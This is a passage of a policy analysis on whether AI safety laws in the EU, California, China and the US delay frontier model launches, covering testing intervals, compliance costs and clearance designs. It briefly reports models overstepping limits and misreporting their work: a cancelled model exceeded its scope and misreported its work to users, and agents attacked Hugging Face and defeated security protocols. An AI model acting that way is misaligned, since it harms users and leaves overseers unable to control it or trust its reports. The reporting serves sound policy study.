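| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio began testing, 2 April | At least 7 days | EU and California |

The figure is a minimum for most of these models. Testers normally get a model after its main training run, so the full pre-release interval was longer by an unknown amount. GPT-4o may be an exception, because its testers used snapshots from different stages of training.

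The times got shorter after the laws began, but the sample is very small and uneven, with only ten models in three years. The four earliest all come from OpenAI, half of the later ones come from Anthropic, and none come from Google, Meta or xAI. GPT-5 counts as a launch under EU rules only because it came out five days after they began, and OpenAI must have done nearly all the preparation before then.

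Comparing the same tester over time removes some of the unevenness. METR had a version of GPT-4.5 for seven days in early 2025, then spent three weeks on o3 and o4-mini that April, three weeks on GPT-5 and two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK AI Security Institute had less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days for Opus 4.5 and three working days for Opus 4.6. METR's testing time rose some months before the EU's duties began, and the UK institute's fell after California's law took effect.

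Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments would have taken significant time. Anthropic launched the model 12 days after Apollo got its first snapshot. California's law was already in force, but it only requires companies to disclose how far outside evaluators took part, so Anthropic had no duty to wait for them.

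A short delay would be very hard to detect in figures like these. The four exact figures since August 2025 (28, 7, 11 and 12 days) have a standard deviation of about nine days. With that much variation, a researcher would need seven or eight launches on each side of a date to reliably detect a two-week delay, and more than 50 on each side to detect a five-day delay.

The table also leaves out every model that a company held back. When OpenAI described its long-horizon model's misbehaviour in July 2026, it had been using the model for about two months and had not launched it. A list of launched models will tend to understate the intervals, since the longest ones haven't ended yet.

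How long staff use a model before launch would be a better measure, but little data exists beyond GPT-4's six months and METR's estimate that the best internal models had a two-month lead in May 2026. These figures again point towards shorter intervals, though METR estimated a gap in ability, not the time a particular model spent inside a company.

### Why frequent launches don't show short intervals

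Developers have launched models quickly since 2025. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview at intervals of 56, 73 and 61 days, not counting smaller models. OpenAI launched at least eight models between August 2025 and November 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's phased rollout began on 3 September (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*).

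It is tempting to conclude that a company launching every two months can't be spending long on documents. But a company can work on several models at once, so its launch rate tells outsiders very little about how long each one takes. Queueing theory has a simple formula for this, known as Little's law:

models in progress = launches per day × days each model takes

If a company launches a model every 63 days and each needs 30 days between the end of training and launch, it has on average about half a model in preparation. If each needs 210 days, as GPT-4 did, it has just over three. A large developer could prepare that many at once, and the public would see the same launch dates in either case.

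Many launches are also new versions of the same underlying model. If a main training run ends on 1 January and the company launches versions on 1 March, 1 May and 1 July, the launches are two months apart, but they come about two, four and six months after the training run ended.

Launch frequency is also a poor way to detect a new legal delay. If every launch after 1 January 2026 came two weeks late, only the gap between launches that included that date would grow. Anthropic's gap across that date, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, was 73 days, 17 days longer than the gap before it and 12 days longer than the one after. That is roughly the increase a two-week delay would cause, but the law is an unlikely explanation because the gap also included Christmas and Anthropic had been publishing system cards at launch for years.

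### Models that reached Europe late

The best data on European launches come from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to their US launches, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26). GovAI examined the causes of 68 cases, which is close to the sum of these counts, so it probably counted a release twice if it was affected in both places.

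GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as computing shortages, missing language support and unfinished products. It calls these attributions tentative, and the study hasn't been formally peer-reviewed. The main regulatory cause was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Images, audio and live video faced greater barriers than text.

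Data protection objections can delay a launch because a company can't resolve them just by assigning more staff, as it can with a missing document. If a privacy regulator doubts that the company was allowed to train on people's posts, the company has to persuade the regulator, change the model or launch elsewhere first.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or prevented any release. The UK is a useful comparison because it has similar data protection law but no AI Act. If the Act's model duties were causing delays, EU releases should have fallen further behind UK releases after August 2025, but no model released to the public between January and May 2026 came late to either the EU or the UK.

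The rate of delays has probably fallen, though the five months without one could still be luck. The four companies released about four models a month on average over the whole dataset, so five months would contain about 20 releases. If each still had an 11% chance of reaching the EU late, the chance of no delays would be about 10%. GovAI suggests that companies now have more experienced compliance teams and stronger commercial reasons to launch everywhere, and that regulators have made data protection rules clearer.

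Europeans waited 71 days longer than Americans for Claude 3 Opus in Anthropic's web app, but European developers could use it through the API from the first day. Anthropic launched the model in 2024, before the AI Act's duties for models existed, and those duties would not explain the same pattern today. API access already places a model on the EU market, so the documents would be due when that access began, even if the app came later.

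Companies often blame "regulation" in general, which makes the AI Act look more important than it has been. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that they most often cite the AI Act, data protection rules and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. A January article in Fortune (2025) listed OpenAI's video generator Sora, Google's Gemini, Meta's AI assistant, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features as held up by European law. All of those delays came before the AI Act's model duties applied. Several of the products were also features of apps and phones, which raise privacy and competition questions that a model's technical documentation doesn't cover.

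GovAI's data cover only ten months of the EU's model duties, all before enforcement began in August 2026. A company that ignored a deadline when it could not be fined may now delay a launch until its paperwork is done. GovAI also thinks American national security concerns may have become the greater barrier for Europeans, because US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Mythos and its widely available Fable model.

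### The launch that OpenAI cancelled

By OpenAI's account, the best-known delay of 2026 was caused by problems with the model rather than by documentation duties. In late September, the company called off the model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it had failed tests of safety, alignment and honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after cancelling the launch.

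AI companies paused training several times before or around the time of the cancellation. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

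The published reasons for all these decisions concern security and the models' behaviour, not documentation duties. OpenAI would have had some incentive to mention such a duty, because blaming a regulator for a late product looks better than admitting that a model failed an honesty test. Companies readily blame regulators for late products in Europe, so OpenAI's silence is fairly good evidence that paperwork wasn't the problem.

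The law could still have played a part even if the explanation didn't mention it. If OpenAI's framework required safeguards that the model lacked, launching it would have broken SB 53. California's attorney general was also investigating OpenAI by then, which would make any company more careful. But a $1 million SB 53 fine is trivial for a company that was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation. OpenAI also had good reasons to cancel the launch without any state law, since customers would probably have noticed a model that exceeded its instructions.

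The pauses will complicate later studies. The pre-release interval starts when the main training run ends, so a pause during that run delays the launch without changing the interval, while a pause during the reinforcement learning that follows makes the interval longer. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning in August 2026, the same month the Commission gained its power to fine. A researcher who finds longer intervals from that month onwards will have trouble separating the effect of the fines from the effect of the Hugging Face attack.

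### What compliance costs

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of compliance costs for general-purpose models. The policy non-profit wrote it during the final negotiations on the AI Act and used it to argue for stricter rules. The analysis compares the extra cost of compliance with the total investment needed to build a model, including chips. The extra costs in euros below are sums of its separate items.

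| Training operations | Investment per model | Extra cost of compliance | Share of investment | Length of extra internal evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% | 3 months |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% | 4 months |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% | 5.3 months |

The Future Society assumes that the internal evaluation requires five additional full-time staff. Three are legal and operations officers at €200,000 a year, and two are researchers who attack the model at about €425,000 a year, the top of a salary range Anthropic had advertised. For the smallest model, three months of their work costs about €362,500. The Future Society also assumes that the evaluation takes a third longer for every tenfold increase in computing power.

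Outside evaluation adds between €101,000 and €410,000, a guess based on interviews and on prices in industries such as car and medical device testing. Documentation and a quality management system add a fixed €360,000. That figure draws on the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, in which the Commission estimated €20,000 to €30,000 for a high-risk AI system's documents and about €330,000 for the quality management system.

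One weakness of these estimates is that they cover the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, which never became law in that form. The Future Society expected that draft to be the most demanding version, but it could not have known what the Code of Practice would contain two years later. Another weakness is that the memo assigns the full price of the chips to one model, which is part of why the shares look small. If a company used the same chips for ten models, the largest model's share would rise from 0.07% to roughly 0.7%, which is still small.

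The more serious problem is that the memo estimates cost rather than delay. Five people working for 5.3 months is about 27 person-months. If they did the work alone, starting when the release candidate was ready, the launch would slip by more than five months, although the cost would still be a tiny fraction of the investment. If 27 people could divide the work perfectly, it would take about a month. The cost estimate is compatible with a long delay or none, depending on how many people the company hires and how early they start.

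Companies have a strong reason to hire enough documentation staff well before a launch. If a new model would bring in €1 billion a year, a two-week delay would postpone about €38 million of sales, or 27 times the estimated compliance cost of the largest model. This may be the best reason to expect few long delays at rich companies. A small developer with a model trained with 10^25 operations and no spare staff has a harder choice.

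Other figures are even less relevant. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reports that the Code of Practice gives no cost estimate and says only that work on systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". The article cites a 2024 estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year after that, but this estimate is for a high-risk system, not a general-purpose model.

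The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of SB 53 includes no figure for companies' costs. It quotes a letter in which the state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations called a $1 million fine for what could be a paperwork error excessive, objected to reporting on internal use every three months, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. In the quoted passages, they did not argue that the bill would delay a release, although that would have been an effective argument against it.

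### Do the duties slow releases or codify existing practice?

Industry claims of delay have been loudest about Europe. The law firm Perkins Coie describes a leading provider, evidently Meta, that refused to sign the Code of Practice and warned that it could stifle innovation and hinder companies that build on frontier models. Evidence since then gives this prediction little support. Meta did delay or withhold about 26% of its releases in the EU, more than any other company in GovAI's data. But it also delayed or withheld about 15% in the UK, where neither the Code nor the AI Act applies, and the dataset covers seven years before the model duties began. Most of Meta's delayed and withheld releases in the EU therefore have another cause.

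The usual reply is that the laws only require what good companies already did. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and pointed to its system cards and published safety policy. This is largely true of Anthropic, but it was less true of Google and xAI, which published their 2025 safety documents weeks after launch. SB 53 would therefore have made them either write faster or launch later.

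The evidence is mixed on whether the EU's Code goes beyond what companies already do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, published by Oxford's AI governance institute, searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each safety measure in a draft of the Code. The paper stresses that a relevant passage doesn't prove legal compliance. For example, a company can mention outside testing in its framework but give testers only three days. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says the final safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". Anthropic could be right about California and CSET about Europe, because the Code's commitments go much further than SB 53's requirements.

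Only testing times allow a direct comparison between companies' practice and the Code. The Code's example of at least 20 business days is about 28 calendar days. Among the table's launches since the EU's duties began, only GPT-5's testers got access that early. If the AI Office insisted that outside evaluators have the model for the whole period, Anthropic would have had to provide access 21 days earlier for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17 days earlier for Opus 4.5 and 16 days earlier for Opus 4.6. The 20 business days include time for preparing tests, which evaluators can do without the model. Still, the Code goes beyond what companies were already doing on testing time.

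Anthropic could have made time for those two or three weeks by sharing an earlier snapshot or delaying the launch. It did neither for Opus 4.6, which launched six months after the EU's duties began, while the AI Office was still treating signatories leniently. Fast launches in that period are weak evidence that full compliance adds no delay, because the companies may not have fully complied.

There are similar signs for the training-content summary. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab acknowledges that OpenAI may not have to publish one for Sol if Luna is its base model. But the 20 missing summaries suggest that many providers launched models without waiting for one.

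The duties may burden companies without delaying launches. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage thought that big companies could comply with that draft, but worried that inefficient or badly aimed rules would distract employees and damage safety's reputation inside companies. A company could launch every model on time and still have its best safety researchers spend a month of each year on forms. If the Commission starts fining providers for missing documents, providers will probably ask the same researchers to write the documents faster.

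## What changes when a model needs government clearance first?

China runs the main clearance system for generative AI. Developers there need approval from officials, who may be slow or refuse. In the United States, several proposals since 2024 go beyond disclosure, but most would let officials stop a dangerous model without requiring approval before every launch.

### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials read that condition broadly, so almost every public chatbot needs a filing. The measures exempt companies that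 develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, such as a bank whose AI assistant is only for its own staff.

The procedure is officially called a filing, but in practice it is a clearance, because a provider normally can't open its own chatbot to the public until the CAC has accepted the file.

The provider first tests its own model. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a technical document that set minimum sample sizes and pass rates for these tests. The document later became the basis for a national standard.

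| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by keyword or classifier | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
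| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything. The question bank covers 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination, breaches of trade secrets and violations of privacy. These risks mostly concern the content of answers, so officials learn little from a high score about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a network on its own.

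A provider can predict the result of these tests fairly well. A model that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time has about a 3% chance of reaching a 90% threshold on 1,000 random questions, while one that gives them 92% of the time has about a 99% chance. A provider that aims a few points above the threshold should therefore pass its own test the first time.

The official review is much less predictable. The provider sends its self-assessment, user agreement, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions to the CAC's provincial office, which also tests the model. The central CAC makes the final decision. In July 2024, an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear. The company asked other firms what they had done, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt, but the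 process took months. Lawyers who advise on filings also commonly estimate several months.

The CAC counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later, or over 30 new ones a month. If each took four months, the regulator would have had more than 120 files open on average, by Little's law. China has shown that a state can review many models, at least when the review consists mainly of checking answers to questions.

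Two changes have made the system more regular. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed can use a simpler registration with the local office. The national standard for security requirements, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

Developers can release a model in other ways before the filing is complete. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen-7B in early August 2023, about six weeks before it announced approval for its chatbot and opened it to the Chinese public. A Chinese company can also serve foreign users straight away, because they don't count as the mainland public. MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, launched its companion app Talkie abroad in mid-2023, some months before the Chinese version. That may have been a commercial choice, but the filing rules did not discourage it. These gaps matter little to a regulator worried about what Chinese users read, but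 they would matter a great deal to one worried about biological weapons, because anybody can download the weights and remove the safeguards.

### SB 1047 in California

California's SB 1047 came closest to a release condition in American law. According to the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside auditing. The bill would also have banned using or releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

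The bill would not have required an official to approve a launch. It would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the field, but developers would still have judged their own models, and the attorney general could have sued if a developer's judgment was wrong. A company with a finished audit and a defensible risk assessment could have launched the same day.

The bill divided Silicon Valley, and several of the largest developers fiercely opposed it, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe to act, but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". SB 53, which he signed a year later, left out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on risky releases.

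### California's recommendations of November 2026

Newsom changed his mind on part of this after the summer's attacks by AI agents. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, cites apparent attempts to use AI to make bioweapons and agents that defeated their developers' security protocols. He asked for recommendations by 16 November, including on a "kill switch", which had been part of the bill he vetoed.

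*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California on 18 November, sets out the resulting proposals. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

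The proposals don't say that a launch must wait for a certificate. A company would have to wait for the outside tester to finish if the legislature required a complete test report before deployment, but could launch while the tester was still working if the law required only ongoing testing.

To order a shutdown, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

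The panel also tried to make testers more independent. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license testers, could revoke their licences, and might assign them to companies instead of letting companies choose. METR's Rif Saurous told a state Senate hearing that testers feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so they are hired again.

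None of this is law. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on shutdown powers and incident reporting. If a law required licensed testers immediately, none would be available. Newsom's September order gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for licensing them, according to Mondaq. The two acts that created the licensing scheme, which Newsom signed earlier that month, don't require developers to get an audit.

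### Federal bills and the voluntary review

Several proposals in Congress would allow the government to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The developer wouldn't need its federally licensed verifier to sign off before launch. A company that defied an order could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

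Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have negotiated a draft bill that would let the government block the release of models it judges unsafe, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers could challenge a decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models, and they had published no text by mid-September. If officials could block a model only after testing it, every launch might in effect have to wait for a test, but if they could act on whatever evidence they had, most launches would go ahead as now.

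Senator Mark Warner's framework would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process to test and verify models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists, which would stop some companies long before they had a release candidate. Crowell & Moring also describe the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, though that would be too late to affect a launch.

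The closest thing the US government has to a working pre-release review is voluntary. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before wider release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, but Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* suggests that taking part may become close to mandatory, because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their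 release schedules.

| Design | To finish before launch | Who could stop a launch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing | Self-assessment, official tests and acceptance of the file | CAC, by refusing or not answering | In force since August 2023 |
| SB 1047 | Safety protocol, risk assessment and safeguards | The developer itself; a court, at the attorney general's request | Vetoed in September 2024 |
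| California's recommendations | Independent testing, with details left to the legislature | State officials in an emergency | Not yet a bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Transparency report | Commerce secretary, on imminent catastrophic risk | In committee, under revision |
| Senate draft | Possibly government tests | The federal government, subject to court review | No text by mid-September |
| June executive order | Up to 30 days of government access, if the developer agrees | Nobody | In force, voluntary |

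The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed text of the federal proposals. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wrote it with Representative Lori Trahan, hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been reworking the bill and may go ahead without him.

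A bill that blocks releases would probably need Republican votes to override a veto, since Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

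### The case for clearance

Clearance could guarantee time for outside testing. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before launch and no legal right to more. A rule giving officials 20 business days with the final candidate would prevent such short reviews. But a law can guarantee that time without giving anyone a veto, by requiring developers to give an approved tester 20 days of access and then letting them launch regardless of the findings. The veto matters only if the tester finds something alarming and the company wants to launch anyway.

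Supporters also hope that clearance would reduce the pressure to rush, since no company could gain by skipping tests. This works only if officials reject weak files. Suppose two companies finish their candidates on the same day and every review takes 30 days. One tests for 20 days and the other for ten. If the authority accepts both files, the hasty company files and launches ten days earlier. If the authority rejects the hasty company's file, that company has to finish the tests and start the 30 days again, which delays its launch by at least 30 days. Competitors in countries without such a rule would not face this delay.

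Another argument for government clearance is that people could trust an official reviewer more, because it doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract. Safety claims about AI rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on testers the companies select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). But an official reviewer may depend on politicians. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists also criticises the June order because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded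 research centres assess the models and the agencies make the final decision.

### The case against clearance

The obvious effect is delay. In the earlier calendar, a company finished its tests and Model Report on day 25 and its product work on day 30, so the documents caused no delay. If officials needed 20 business days to review the report, the launch would move to day 45, 15 business days late. The fast company, whose product was ready on day 15, would launch 30 business days late instead of ten. Officials could avoid much of this delay by following the tests as they happened. If they needed only five business days after receiving the report, the slower company would still launch on day 30.

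Few officials can do this work, and small shortages cause surprisingly long queues. Suppose one team reviews models one at a time and takes a week on average, so it can handle about four a month. In the standard queueing model, with arrivals and review times that vary randomly, the average time from filing to decision is

1 / (models the team can review per month − models filed per month)

When developers file three models a month, the average time from filing to clearance is one month, even though each review takes a week. At 3.6 models a month, it is two and a half months. A small increase in filings makes everyone wait much longer, and developers tend to file in clusters because they launch in response to each other.

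California and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would use private verifiers to add review capacity. That helps if the verifiers are good, but it again raises the problem of who chooses and pays them. Narrowing the scope of review would also help. China reviews hundreds of services a year, whereas OpenAI, one of the busiest frontier developers, launched about eight models in fifteen months. Reviewing only models trained with more than 10^26 operations could give each one far more attention with fewer staff.

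Critics also fear that a company facing a long review will keep its best models for internal use. Launch paperwork is too small a burden to provide much of a motive, but a six-month review with an uncertain outcome might. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by extending the emergency power to internal use, so a company couldn't escape a suspension simply by not launching. The secretary would still need to know what was happening inside the company, so the power depends on the verifier's access. China's rules don't cover internal use, and companies can also avoid clearance by releasing weights or serving foreign customers. A country that wanted clearance for safety reasons would have to cover all three.

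### Reviews without a deadline

A fixed review period is inconvenient, but a company can plan around it. If the period is 30 days, the company can file 30 days before its intended launch, book servers for that date and do other work in the meantime. If the authority has no deadline, the company doesn't know when to book anything.

Suppose that out of ten reviews, five take 20 business days, three take 40 and two take 90, for an average of 40. A company that plans for the average has a one in five chance of launching ten weeks late, with idle servers and waiting customers. To be 90% sure of its launch date, it has to plan for 90 days. Half the time, it would then get clearance 70 business days early and then wait while its model became outdated and competitors caught up. A fixed 40-day review would take the same time on average and let the company launch 50 business days sooner than if it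 planned for 90.

In the voluntary American review, a developer may first ask the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model" and, if it is, provide access for up to 30 days. The order sets no response times, which could make development planning uncertain, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. Suppose a company asks on 1 March and wants to launch on 20 April. If the answer comes on 10 March, the access period ends by 9 April and doesn't delay the launch. If it comes on 10 April, the period could run until 10 May, and the company has to choose between launching 20 days late and explaining to the National Security Agency why it is launching before the period ends.

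A deadline would solve part of the problem, especially if the company could launch once it had passed. China's older rules on recommendation algorithms give the CAC 30 working days to process a complete file, while the generative AI measures set no time limit of their own. But officials who run out of time may either let a model through without reading its file or reject it to be safe. They can also delay the start of the review period by declaring the file incomplete. The European Commission's first-phase review of large mergers, for example, has a legal limit of 25 working days, but companies often spend months beforehand discussing drafts with officials so that the Commission will accept the notification as complete.
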